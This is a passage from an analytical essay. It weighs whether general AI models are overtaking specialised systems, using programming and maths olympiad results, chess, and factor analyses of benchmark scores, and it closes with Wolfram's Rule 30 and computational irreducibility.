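The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Its six problems have subtasks that earn points separately. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) describes o1-ioi, a system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 contest. OpenAI built it from o1, a general language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained the model further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which of its attempts to submit.

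The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on 256 random inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned measure of quality and penalties for failing tests, which OpenAI had tuned on problems from earlier years. It submitted its top candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks, up to the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem.

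| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, simple selection | 50 | 395.64 |

The strategy added 57 points, but the total of 213 was only at the 49th percentile of contestants. Gold required about 360. With the relaxed limit, o1-ioi passed that mark, so it had written many correct programs that it could not distinguish from the wrong ones.

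OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, which was enough for gold. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking answers. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

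On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the full strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the strategy. As such ratings are usually interpreted, o3's 510-point lead means it would finish ahead about 95% of the time.

A specialist therefore lost its lead within months. But OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the strategy, so we don't know whether specialising had become less valuable. The comparison's only measurement of the gain from specialising is the 541 rating points it added to o1.

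Hand-designed selection remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) similarly generated many solutions, then grouped and ranked them. This brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems, which fits the evidence that harnesses help weaker models more.

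### From formal proofs to ordinary language

Two specialised systems came one point short of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a year before general models settled the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2025. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

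*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network suggests possible next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search procedure follows the most promising sequences. The network learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal problems. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on them until it could prove the original.

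In 2025 Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model, with a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the differences from the year before.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
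| Problem statements | Experts translated them into formal language | The model read the official text |
| Time | From 19 seconds to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour sessions |
| Search | Formal proof steps, plus training on variants | Parallel reasoning in ordinary language |
| Score | 28 | 35 |

The scores exaggerate the change, because the two contests had different problems. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, as did only five human contestants, while Gemini failed to solve the hardest problem of 2025. The working conditions are better evidence of the change, because Gemini, a general model, did not need the experts who translated the problems for AlphaProof or the days of extra training AlphaProof needed on each one.

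Google DeepMind still gave Gemini some specialised help, including additional training on mathematical proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching IMO problems. OpenAI described its gold-medal model as more general. In a statement on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. His colleague Jerry Tworek spoke of "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

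By 2026 general models needed even less help. Anthropic gave the new IMO problems to Claude Opus 5 without tools or a harness and collected four solutions to each. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the contest's organisers gave perfect scores to systems from Huawei and RedNote. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. The IMO can no longer measure a specialised system's advantage, because a general model can already get full marks.

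Suppose someone thought the singularity and the anti-singularity were equally likely. They gave general models a 70% chance of overtaking specialists this quickly in both Olympiads if AI was heading for the singularity, and a 40% chance if it was heading for the anti-singularity. The result would raise their probability of the singularity from 50% to 64%. These figures are invented, and they cover both contests together because the same advance in training for reasoning lies behind both results.

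### Proofs that a computer can check

General models took longer to catch up at writing formal proofs. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 Olympiad-style problems in Lean. It solved only seven, with 128 attempts at each problem. Giving it a correct proof in ordinary language did not raise that number, so the main difficulty was writing valid Lean.

The researchers then built a harness called LEAP around the same model, with no further training. If LEAP can't prove a theorem directly, it writes a plan that divides the theorem into smaller results, or lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem would follow from them, and a language model assesses whether they are easier to prove. LEAP then tries to prove each lemma in the same way and saves every proof for reuse.

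With LEAP, Gemini solved 70% of the problems. Aristotle, a system with specialised proving components that had reached gold standard at the 2025 IMO, solved 48%, and models specialised for Lean solved 5%. LEAP also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics contest, while Aristotle solved nine. Specialised training was still competitive on the Putnam. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a system trained to use proof tools, solved 11.

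Whether LEAP's success counts in favour of general models depends on whether "specialised" refers only to the model or also to the harness. The model is general, but people designed the harness for formal proofs, and it accounts for most of the score. An indicator based on the model alone would record a defeat for specialised systems and leave out the large gain from specialising the harness. LEAP's procedure of dividing a problem, checking the parts and reusing results could suit many fields, though few of them have a checker as strict as Lean.

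### *The Bitter Lesson*

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, is the best-known general argument that specialised knowledge loses to general methods. Researchers build their knowledge of a field into a program because it helps in the short term, but the gains level off and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from cheaper computation. Eventually a simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes the program. Sutton thought two methods, search and learning, could keep improving with more computation almost without limit.

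In one of his examples, from the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech-recognition programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In another, a machine that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later. In a later example, on a much shorter timescale, methods that o3 had learned replaced o1-ioi's strategy.

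Sutton's argument is about general methods, though, and a general method can produce specialised systems. The 1997 chess machine could only play chess. If researchers applied search and learning separately to a thousand fields, they might produce a thousand specialists. *The Bitter Lesson* would still be correct in that world, even though it would look like the anti-singularity.

Sutton shares a premise with *The Anti-Singularity*. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and build only the methods that can discover this complexity. *The Anti-Singularity* starts from similar complexity and concludes that no one system will master it. The two disagree about how much of this complexity such methods can discover, and the methods' victories over hand-written knowledge don't settle that question.

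Some critics dispute Sutton's history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. For instance, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton acknowledges this design but regards it as minimal compared with what earlier programs contained. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation and general methods keep winning, but asks for which problems this holds. Sutton's examples come from games, speech and images, where researchers can obtain huge numbers of examples or simulate them easily, so they are weak evidence about fields where each example is expensive.

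### Chess and other fields where specialists lead

Specialised chess programs have kept their lead for decades. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the language models tested, o3 at a low reasoning setting, played better than the average chess.com user. The average user is rated about 611, compared with 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, and the best chess programs are stronger than any human.

Newer models play much better. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was roughly level over 20 games with the chess program Stockfish, limited to a rating of 2200. But Gemini chose from a list of possible moves that Stockfish supplied, which made its task easier.

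*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models at chess without giving them a list of legal moves. A model received the position and the moves so far, and lost if it proposed four illegal moves in a row. Gemini 3 Pro came first, more than 1,000 rating points above Claude Opus 4.5. Both were leading general models, so the gap suggests that chess ability depends heavily on what developers choose to train.

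Language models can learn to play chess very well if someone trains them for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimated a rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess, above that of about 90% of grandmasters. Developers of general models have little reason to train their models this heavily on chess, because a model with access to a computer can run Stockfish.

The survival of specialised chess programs is weak evidence against the singularity, because a superintelligence would probably use one too, given that it needs so little computing power. If specialised programs had a 90% chance of staying ahead at chess in the singularity and a 98% chance in the anti-singularity, seeing them ahead would lower belief in the singularity only from 50% to 48%.

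AlphaFold and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's specialised networks for protein structure and weather, learned from measured protein structures and decades of weather records. A contest against a language model that had learned mostly from text would therefore also be a poor test. A more revealing test would be to give a general model the same data and see whether it could build an equally good network without expert help.

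### Small models trained for one job

Companies often need a model to do one narrow job many times, such as sorting messages into categories. They can use a frontier model or fine-tune a much smaller one by training it on examples of the job.

In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts. This small specialist beat one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806), and lost to another, Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

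The choice of opponent matters in larger contests too. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 80.0% to 64.6% on one programming test, while Sol led on several tests of long tasks. Comparing each specialist with the best general model for its task therefore sets the specialists against several general models, which makes the specialists' advantage look smaller than it would against any single general model.

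Training on a narrower field doesn't always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general model with 8 billion parameters to a version fine-tuned for medicine. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialised terms. The fine-tuning placed too much weight on particular parts of the network without reorganising what the model knew.

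Where specialising does help, the gain can be small. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained models with under a billion parameters to identify relationships between the people and things named in a text. The specialist models scored 0.772 on general writing and 0.789 on literature. A single model trained on both scored 0.753 and 0.763, about two to three percentage points lower.

These small models also rivalled frontier models, but the frontier models had received no examples of the task. Part of a fine-tuned model's advantage comes from learning how particular people apply their labels. Even a superintelligence could not know where one research team had drawn the line between anxiety and ordinary worry unless someone showed it. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model the same examples.

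Small specialists may also survive because they are cheap. *Exstill* (2026), a report promoting a chip for running small models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The same researchers estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three agent systems. The indicator is therefore evidence about the limits of intelligence only if it measures the best performance available at any price.

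### Confounds in the contests

Many of the specialised systems in these contests rely on general models. o1-ioi was o1 with extra training and a selection procedure. A version of Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems into Lean. When an Olympiad problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Gemini therefore contributed to AlphaProof's silver-medal score, and a better general model would have improved the specialised system too.

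Tools also blur the division between general and specialised systems. A general model that runs Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of them chose the moves. Testers can forbid tools, as Anthropic did in its IMO test, but the result then doesn't measure what the model can achieve in practice. Reporting scores with and without tools would show how much the model depends on specialised systems that other people built.

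Contests also have unusually clear scoring, since a program either passes the tests or fails, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts without a person judging each one. The IOI results show how valuable automatic checking can be. Hand-designed selection raised o1-ioi's score by 57 points over random choice, and checking up to 10,000 attempts per problem against the official tests raised it by a further 149.

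General models might catch up more slowly in fields where results can't be scored quickly by an agreed standard. But specialists would also be harder to build in those fields, because AlphaProof and o1-ioi depended on automatic checks as much as the general models did. How quickly general models overtook specialists in the Olympiads is therefore a poor guide to how long a specialist in medicine or management would keep its lead.

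## Whether scores on different tests rise together

Contests compare systems on one kind of task at a time, but researchers can also test the same models on many kinds of task to see whether their scores rise together. If general intelligence exists, a model that is good at mathematics should usually be good at law and programming too, because one ability helps with all of them. If ability is a collection of skills specific to each field, a score in one field should be a poor guide to scores in others, and the scores should diverge as developers improve each skill separately.

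*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the method to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. Spearman attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called *g*. Psychologists still argue over whether *g* is a real capacity of the mind or only a convenient summary of test scores. AI researchers apply the same statistics to models' benchmark scores.

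### Correlations and components

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A correlation matrix lists the coefficient for every pair of tests. Suppose many models take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.7.

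| | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Researchers first rescale each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. In this example the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 7.2, which is the total of all nine numbers in the table. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, which divides this figure by 3 and leaves 2.4. The first component therefore accounts for 2.4 ÷ 3 = 80% of the variance, and the other two account for 10% each.

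If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k* of the variance. That share would be 33% even for three unrelated tests, and only 73% for ten tests that correlate at 0.7, so a high share is easier to get with few tests. Separate groups of skills would produce more than one large component. For example, four tests that form two unrelated pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, give two components that each account for 47.5% of the variance.

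Many studies use a related method, factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Some of the percentages it produces are shares of the common variation only, so they can't always be compared with the percentage of total variation that a principal component explains.

### One large factor

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early analysis of this kind in 2024, using 591 language models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%. Ilić and Gignac still preferred to call what they had measured "achievement", because the scores resembled crystallised intelligence, which depends on acquired knowledge, and showed little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

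Epoch AI later found a similar pattern in newer models. It calculated rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the models and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test was therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

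Epoch AI used this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the difficulty. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The evidence for a single dimension of capability is that one number per model reproduces the scores on 39 benchmarks well. The index's rise over time isn't evidence for it, because the index is built on the assumption that there is only one dimension.

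*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. In the 96 rows with complete scores, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Some of Zhu's rows are the same model at different reasoning settings, but there was still a dominant factor among the 89 distinct models that remained after duplicates were removed. The two results are not independent, because both papers used scores from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

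A common factor also appears in tests that have no single right answer. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in scores across 83 models. The share was 85.5% on tasks judged by a language model and 73.6% on tasks scored by formula, so part of the agreement may reflect how the judges score. In *CogBattery* (2026), 54 models took human cognitive tests from psychology, and the statistics supported two dimensions rather than one.

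The number of factors depends partly on how researchers count them. Zhu notes that one earlier team found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60. The scale of the scores also matters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found one dominant factor across 19 reasoning tasks, with 72% of the shared variance. After he transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve, he found two large factors, with 41% and 37%. A similar transformation of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The positive correlations are therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

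### Common factors without a common ability

Test scores can also show a general factor when all skills are purely local. According to the sampling theory of the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, which Krakauer describes, mental tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each of three tests uses a random 700 of them. Any two tests then share about 490 skills, their scores correlate at 0.7, and the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. The correlation matrix is the same as in the earlier example, even though no general ability produces it. To raise scores in such a world, a developer would have to teach the skills one by one.

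Scores also rise together because developers teach many skills at once. Suppose that programming, law and medicine require completely separate training data. A company with a larger budget can buy more of all three kinds, so its model will score higher on every test, and the common factor will measure budget. Kearns found a related pattern in open models, whose sizes are public. When he controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But size might cause general ability, in which case controlling for it removes some of what researchers want to measure.

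Pooling old and new models has a similar effect. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test, whether or not the tests measure the same ability, and Epoch AI warns that this tends to make benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Adjusting every score for date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the true change could be zero. When Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models on five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between tests remained positive.

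Tests can also correlate because they measure nearly the same thing. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% factor this way, as a sign that many benchmarks are redundant. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between different categories counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the categories it named were mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are more like one another than like negotiation or nursing.

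Studies of whether scores rise together can include only models that have been scored on many tests, and this limit may matter more than the choice of tests. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and cannot answer law exam questions, so these studies leave it out. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it includes a model in its index, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. Even if AI led to many excellent specialised systems, leaderboards might still list only the general models, and those models' scores might still rise together.

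### The fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer thinks AI is becoming less general in Spearman's sense. He grouped models into four periods and, for each period, analysed their scores on four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
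| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when developers released models trained to reason at length. In Krakauer's account, these models became better than others at hard reasoning, while others remained strong at recalling knowledge, so scores began to vary along a second dimension. If this specialisation continued, scores on different tests would become less correlated, as the anti-singularity predicts.

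However, the figure of 64% rests on only four models and would not be surprising even if their scores were random. Two sets of four random numbers have a squared correlation of one third on average, and with random scores on four tests, the first component would account for more than half of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he added the models in order of release and analysed them together, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%.

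A narrower range of models could also produce almost exactly this fall, without any change in the nature of intelligence. Suppose the spread (standard deviation) in general ability between models is three times the spread in the part of each score that is specific to one test. The tests then correlate at 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If a later group of models is closer in general ability, so that the two spreads are equal, the correlation drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%.

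Saturated tests add to the problem, because once the best models all score above 90%, the remaining differences between them come largely from chance and from errors in the questions, which don't correlate from one test to another. By 2025 the leading models had passed 90% on several of the benchmarks in Krakauer's data. Researchers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but then they no longer measure the same thing over time.

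Krakauer's second argument for specialisation is that when he removed the first component from five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting what five scores have in common makes the remainders cancel one another out, and this alone gives an average of about −0.25 if the remainders are similar in size. However, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53. These groups were not entirely stable, as the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods.

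### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after the main dimension is accounted for. The first component explained about half of the variance, less than in the other studies, and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was close to what random data could produce. Models scored high on it if they were strong at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The author's colleague recognised this description as Claude, Anthropic's model. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest.

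The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The deep world matches what believers in the singularity expect of intelligence, while the contingent world is close to the anti-singularity's collection of local skills.

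Epoch AI's author treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and without similar investment in advanced mathematics its models did not become exceptional at it. If a single ability were behind all skills, the work on coding should have improved the models' mathematics more. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is similar evidence, since they would need less of it if skills carried over easily. But what models learn from specialised data might also carry over well, and a company might buy the data only because it is the quickest way to please a particular group of customers.

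The two worlds differ more in what they imply for the future than in the scores they produce now. If ability is deep, progress in a few fields should bring progress in fields that nobody is working on. If it is contingent, developers have to pay for each improvement. AI might still become very broad in that case, because the companies have enough money and their methods can absorb almost any kind of data. The essay's author doubts that anything in principle stops training from covering every task, but thinks this kind of progress would last only as long as the investment did. A slump in AI spending would therefore help show which world we are in, because neglected skills would keep improving only if ability is deep.

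Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 models more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. They then used a model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its performance on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Accurate predictions like these don't by themselves show that scores on all tests rise together, because the method estimated several narrower abilities for each model as well as a general one, and it predicted better than a method with a general ability alone.

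Those tasks were new only to the model under test, because Krumdick and colleagues already knew how 55 other models had done on them. They used those results to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it required. Their success shows that language models have similar strengths and weaknesses, as we would expect of systems with similar designs and training data. Zhu's predictions have the same limitation. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on a test of professional work, and a version with three factors explained 81%. That small improvement suggests there is more than one dimension, but the improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Neither study shows how a model would do at something its developers had never thought of.

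### Uneven ability within one model

Models that solve research problems still make mistakes that a child would not. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily, grouped in families of four close variants. One requires counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them at the front of a picture, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

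The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family of questions, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. They could solve every family when given several attempts, so their failures came more from unreliability than from a complete lack of ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

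These figures probably overstate how uneven the models are. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five leading models had failed in a way that would look absurd to an ordinary person. A test made up of optical illusions and probability puzzles that most people get wrong would make people look just as foolish. Still, the weakness in vision also appears in *HumanSightBench* (2026), where accuracy at counting objects ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even for models that did much better overall. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models got the same 16% of the 2,876 questions wrong in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at judging colours.

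A strong general factor shows that some models are better than others at most tasks, but all of them may still be bad at a particular task, because correlations only reflect how models compare with one another. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in mathematics and 10%, 15% and 20% at counting objects. The correlation between the two tests is 1, although all three models are bad at counting. Factor analysis therefore can't detect a weakness that every model shares.

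Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. The models' combined score correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but their results on one test, a set of visual puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models at most, the true correlation for the puzzles could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The memory test gave clearer evidence that the difficulty lies partly in pictures. The models had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only an image of the boxes and 0.989 when the researchers added a written description.

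Weaknesses like these are compatible with both the singularity and the anti-singularity. In the singularity they are temporary, because a superintelligence would either overcome them or write a program to do the counting. In the anti-singularity, minds that developed on text will always have them, and new ones should appear whenever a model enters an unfamiliar setting. If developers fix counting by training on millions of pictures of mugs, the improvement fits either view. Better evidence of general intelligence would be an improvement in counting that developers hadn't worked on.

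### Kevin Kelly's argument against a single scale

Some critics think the search for a general factor is misguided. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a Technium essay that predates today's language models, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from animals to people to machines. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks human intelligence is also specialised for survival on this planet, and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

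He also argues from engineering that a designer can't make a machine the best at everything, because improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. A mind built to do everything will therefore do each thing less well than a specialist. He expects AIs to surpass people in many respects, but doubts that any single AI will do everything better than people do. He predicts a great variety of new minds, much like the many new kinds of animal that appeared in the Cambrian period, rather than an intelligence explosion. *The Anti-Singularity* describes a very similar world.

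The lack of a single scale of intelligence does not rule out superintelligence. I. J. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which we can check without combining the activities into one score. If a machine beat the best human on each of a hundred scales, it would be ahead however we weighted them. "Smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning, even though we still couldn't rank parrots against octopuses.

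Kevin Kelly's case against such a machine therefore depends on the trade-offs, which apply most strictly to designs with the same resources and technology. A new computer can be faster than an old one, hold more data and use less power, even though its designers had to compromise among all three. Similarly, a later AI could beat both people and earlier AIs at everything but still be worse than a specialist of its own generation in that specialist's field. We would expect scores on different benchmarks to correlate positively if differences in resources and technology between models outweighed the trade-offs. So positive correlations don't show that the trade-offs are absent, and specialised systems still beat general models in some contests.

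The general factor is also weaker evidence against his view than it first appears. Psychologists find *g* by comparing people with each other, and Krakauer cites evidence of a similar factor among mice. Neither finding lets us rank mice and people on one scale. Today's language models mostly share one basic design and learn from overlapping text, so they may be more like individuals of one species than like different species. Even if they have a common factor, there could still be the variety of minds Kevin Kelly describes if future AIs have very different designs.

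### Gains on tasks that nobody trained for

The Epoch AI article proposes a test to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model had seen its questions, and check whether the scores still followed the general dimension. This would be difficult because outsiders don't know what developers included in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. The well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models fail.

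Outside researchers could reduce both problems. They could write tests in many obscure fields after the models' release, keep them secret, and publish every result. They could also compare only models released within a few months of one another, so that general progress over time did not create the correlation. That comparison would require many more models than Krakauer had in his last period. A model might still do well on an obscure test because its makers had trained it on a similar one.

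A developer could run a much better experiment by changing a model's training and measuring the effect. It would make two copies of the model and train both further with the same amount of computing. One copy would train only on programming, and the other would continue with the ordinary mixture of data. Independent examiners would then test both in programming and in distant fields such as contract law, crop diseases and the rules of an invented language. If the first copy finished 10 points ahead of the second in programming and an average of 4 points ahead in the distant fields, the ratio of 0.4 would measure how far the training carried over.

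The result would need careful interpretation, because practice at programming might teach a model to check its work or follow instructions, which helps on any exam. The researchers could test for this by including tasks that require new concepts as well as care. They should also repeat the experiment with other subjects and several generations of models. In the deep world, the ratio should be well above zero for distant fields and stay steady or rise as models improve. In the contingent world, it should shrink towards zero as the tests move further from the subject used in training.

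Such an experiment could reveal much more than another table of correlations, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose the chance of finding a large common factor on public benchmarks is 95% in the singularity and 80% in the anti-singularity. Finding one would raise belief in the singularity from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose the chance of finding strong gains in distant, untrained fields is 60% in the singularity and 15% in the anti-singularity. Finding them would raise that belief from 50% to 80%, and failing to find them would lower it to 32%.

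## Discrete mathematics and processes with no shortcut

Even an AI that was good at every kind of task would have to work through every step of a process that has no shortcut. *The Anti-Singularity* uses this property, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, to argue that trial and error will remain the best method in many fields. The post's example is Rule 30, a process simple enough for anyone to run by hand.

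### Rule 30

Rule 30 acts on a row of cells, each of which is black (1) or white (0). A cell's colour in the next row depends on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

"Centre OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the two values it compares is 1. If the first row has a single black cell and all the others are white, the pattern grows like this:

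| Row | Cells | Centre cell |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

Some parts of the pattern are easy to predict. The last cell shown in each row is always black, and from row 1 onwards the cell before it alternates between black and white, so it must be white in row 1,000,000. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* proves that there is more order of this kind near the right-hand edge, and that every diagonal line of cells parallel to the left-hand edge eventually repeats itself.

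Nobody has found such a regularity in the centre column. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram counted 500,768 black cells among the first million. A million tosses of a fair coin would land at least that far from an even split about one time in eight, so the column looks random by this test. The mathematician Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no pair of columns can repeat, but this leaves open whether the centre column repeats by itself.

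In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever repeats, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. Elementary CA Zoo's *Elementary CAs · Rule 30* lists all three as unproved. The third concerns irreducibility, but proving it would not rule out a method much faster than the direct one. Wolfram (2019) explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the direct method takes about *n*² updates, or a trillion for row 1,000,000. Even if Wolfram is right that no method can take fewer than about *n* steps, there might be one that takes only a million.

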